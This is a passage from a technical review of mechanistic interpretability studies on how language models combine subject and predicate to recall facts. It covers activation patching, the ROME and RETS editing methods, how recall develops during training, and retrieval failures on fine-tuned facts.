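In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find where the predicate has its effect. They added random noise to the predicate's words, restored internal outputs one at a time from an undisturbed run, and measured how far the right object's probability recovered. In GPT-J, restoring an output at the predicate's last token raised the probability by 3.15 percentage points on average. At every other position, the average was 0.06 points or less. Llama-2-7B showed the same pattern, but the effect at the last token was only 0.06 points.

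This concentration is less surprising because the predicate's last token was also the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The researchers also examined the 50 words that the vector at that token favoured most. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the share of suitable objects among these words rose until about layer 36. The model seems to assemble candidates for the predicate gradually, much as the additive account describes.

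When the subject comes before the predicate in a prompt, ROME changes the vector at the subject's name, before the model has processed the predicate. Liu and colleagues built an alternative called RETS, which edits a later layer at the predicate's last token and adds a constraint to protect facts about other subjects. They compared the methods on relation specificity, defined here as the share of questions about the subject's other properties for which the model still ranks its original answer above the edit target. RETS scored 78.5 percent in GPT-2 XL and 83.3 percent in GPT-J, compared with 41.1 and 48.5 percent for ROME.

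The table gives the full comparison for GPT-J.

| Edit | Paraphrases | Other predicates, same subject | Same predicate, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, at the subject | 99.0% | 48.5% | 79.4% |
| RETS without the subject constraint | 82.0% | 90.7% | 23.7% |
| RETS | 74.2% | 83.3% | 65.5% |

Without the constraint, the edit at the predicate spreads to other subjects, which is the opposite of ROME's failure. The constraint prevents much of this spread, but RETS still does worse than ROME on paraphrases and on other subjects. The position of an edit therefore affects which part of the query triggers the new object, but this does not show that the model originally stored the fact at that position. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* that models seem to accept edits in many different places.

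*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) measured when the predicate and the subject each take effect at the last token. It used a version of the swap described for Einstein and Curie on four models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. If a vector from a question about France's language makes the model answer "French" when asked for France's capital, the vector has transferred the predicate. If a vector from a question about Japan's capital makes the model answer "Tokyo" to the same question, it has transferred the subject.

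The predicate took effect 10 to 16 layers before the subject, a gap of 31 to 44 percent of the model's depth. In Llama-3-8B, for example, the predicate took effect from layer 10 and the subject from layer 20. Here, an effect starts at the first layer where more than 40 percent of swaps succeeded, provided the next layer tested also exceeded 40 percent. Other thresholds changed the size of the gap but not the order.

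Information about the subject was available earlier, at the subject's own token. In early layers, copying the vector at that token changed the answer in 90 to 100 percent of cases, while copying the last token's vector changed it in about 2 percent. This pattern reversed in late layers.

In a further control, more relevant to the three hypotheses, Agarwal copied a vector from a question about Japan's language into the question about France's capital. At the best layer for each model, this produced the equivalent of "French" in 79 to 86 percent of cases and the equivalent of "Japanese" in at most 11 percent. The model had applied a predicate from one prompt to the subject of another. Pure generic association cannot explain this, since the answer changed while the subject stayed the same, and neither can recall tied to one complete sentence.

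A plain sum of the subject's and predicate's contributions could still produce this result, because capitals and languages are different kinds of answer. The copied vector might raise the scores of languages, and the name "France" might then raise French above the others. A stricter test would swap "was born in" and "died in" for pairs of people who were each born where the other died. The study also used short prompts, and several of its predicates were grammatical, such as a verb's past tense, so it provides little evidence on whether reworded predicates produce interchangeable vectors.

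### How recall develops during training

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tracked how recall developed in a small model trained from scratch on biographies of invented people. It tested the model on each person with sentence patterns the model had not seen used for that person, so the model could not succeed by repeating a stored sentence.

Learning had three phases. The model first learned how common each object was for each predicate, which let it do about as well as the best possible guess from the predicate alone. Its performance then plateaued, for longer when the data included more people. The model learned which objects belonged to which people only after this plateau.

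During the plateau, the model was learning where to direct its attention. To test whether this caused the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model but replaced its attention weights with those of a model that had already passed the plateau. The new model had no plateau. Weights from very early in training were worse than untrained ones, probably because they directed more attention to the words for the predicate than to the person's name.

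This makes sense if the model has to connect an error in the predicted object to the person's name before it can store anything about that person. Until then, most of the correction goes to irrelevant tokens. Recall by subject and predicate thus developed out of guessing by predicate alone, with no sign of an earlier stage of rote memorisation. These biographies never recurred word for word, so the order could be different with repeated text.

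The researchers then fine-tuned the trained model on new people. Its attention patterns remained stable, but it quickly lost much of what it had learned about the original people, before learning much about the new ones. A simple network with no attention showed similar losses, which suggests that the new facts disrupted those already stored in the feed-forward layers. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped only partly.

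### Facts that a model stores but does not use

The study by Dai and colleagues suggests that a newly fine-tuned model can have the necessary facts but fail to combine them. They trained six models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 facts at a time from the biomedical and academic databases. One fact was that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo, and another was that the drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3. They then asked the models which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in the embryo.

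All six models recalled over 97 percent of the facts when asked the training questions, but answered only 5 to 18 percent of the chained questions. To find out why, the researchers used a method they call self-patching. They copied the vectors at the first entity in the question ("embryo" in this example) from one layer into another layer of the same model as it processed the same question, trying every combination of layers.

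The table shows the biomedical results for four of the models. The last column is a control in which the vectors came from an unrelated question.

| Model | Trained facts recalled | Chained questions, no change | Own vectors moved | Unrelated vectors inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.8% | 7.8% | 44.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.7% | 11.4% | 54.2% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6% | 12.4% | 50.4% | 19.4% |
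| Llama-3.2-3B | 99.3% | 12.6% | 40.4% | 20.7% |

Moving the vectors multiplied the score by 2.2 to 6.2 across all six models and both databases. The vectors came from the model's own processing of the same question, so they gave it no new information. The natural explanation is that the model had stored the facts, but they were not in the layers that could use them. Moving vectors from early or late layers into middle ones worked best. Vectors from the original training question worked in much the same combinations of layers, which suggests that the vectors contained the trained fact rather than something peculiar to the chained question.

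The size of the improvement is harder to interpret, because Dai and colleagues counted a question as recovered if any combination of layers gave the right answer. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers, so each question had 1,296 chances to be recovered. If each chance had an independent 1-in-2,000 probability of success by luck, about 48 percent of the questions would appear to be recovered. The combinations are far from independent, so luck probably explains much less than this. But the control with unrelated vectors does not measure the effect of luck fairly, because it moved vectors only between matching layers, which gave each question just 36 chances. A fairer control would try unrelated vectors in all 1,296 combinations.

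In a second experiment, the researchers added a term to the training objective that pulled the entity's vector in a middle layer towards its vector in a later one. They chose the two layers beforehand, in a small pilot with Qwen2.5-3B, and used the same relative depths in three other models. Without patching during the test, accuracy on chained questions rose from 8.5 to 16.6 percent in Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 9.6 to 18.7 percent in Qwen2.5-3B. In the two Llama models, it rose from 8.9 to 10.6 percent and from 13.2 to 15.7 percent.

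These improvements support the idea that the location of information matters, but they are much smaller than the best-combination scores. They also do not show that the information simply arrives too late, because pulling the middle layer towards an earlier one in the pilot also raised the score, from 10.2 to 15.9 percent.

The study is stronger evidence that models store usable information than that they store facts in the full sense. The chained question repeats part of the training question ("expressed in embryo"), so similarity-based recall could supply the first step. The researchers also added no control facts to the chaining data, so a link from "embryo" to IGFBP3 that ignored the predicate might be enough. The results do show that failure on a chained question is weak evidence that the separate facts are missing.

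### From pretrained facts to newly fine-tuned ones

Most evidence about how models combine subject and predicate comes from facts learned in pretraining, often from many differently worded texts. It might not apply to facts that a model has just learned from a single template.

Nief and colleagues fine-tuned four models on invented film casts, then generated answers while switching between the original and fine-tuned parameters from token to token. They counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top five predictions. Using the fine-tuned parameters only at the first actor's name and the last token nearly restored the fully fine-tuned model's accuracy, while using them everywhere except these two positions left accuracy close to zero.

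In some cases, one of the two positions was enough. A new fact can therefore affect the vector at the subject's name, or the model can look up the fact at the last token from a name vector that does not contain it. For this late lookup, the feed-forward layers and the matrix that combines the attention heads' outputs had to come from a model trained on the fact itself, but the rest of the attention mechanism could come from a model trained on similar sentences about other facts. This is consistent with Zucchet and colleagues' finding that attention patterns remain stable during fine-tuning, and suggests that models fit new facts into existing retrieval mechanisms.

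The studies of pretrained models may still give too favourable a picture. Niwa and colleagues kept only questions that the models answered correctly, and Chughtai and colleagues kept those where the right answer ranked in the top ten. Both studies therefore describe successful recall, whereas a common difficulty with newly trained facts is that recall fails when the wording changes.

*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* examines a model that learned facts but could not retrieve them from a differently worded prompt. Pythia-410M, a small model, learned invented capitals from sentences such as "The capital of X is Y". It completed 99.5 percent of them correctly, but none when the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:". When the researchers replaced the vector at the last token of the list entry with the corresponding vector from the trained wording, accuracy rose to 96.3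 percent. The opposite replacement lowered accuracy on the trained wording from over 99 percent to 2.3 percent. Replacing the vector at the country's name had no effect.

The model had therefore stored the capitals in a form it could retrieve from the list entry, but the ending of the prompt prevented retrieval. Recall did not depend on the complete trained sentence, because a vector from a sentence about another country worked almost as well (95.1 percent). These results do not fit strict rote memorisation, even though the model's answers looked like a clear case of it.

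Generic association is harder to rule out. A vector from a sentence about a country's currency also made the model produce the capital, in 94.6 percent of cases. Later layers may still use the word "capital" in the list entry, but the main experiment taught only one fact about each country, so the model could have produced the capital without using the predicate. Teaching it each country's largest port as well would show whether the copied vector lets it retrieve the right city or only the one it most strongly links to the country's name.
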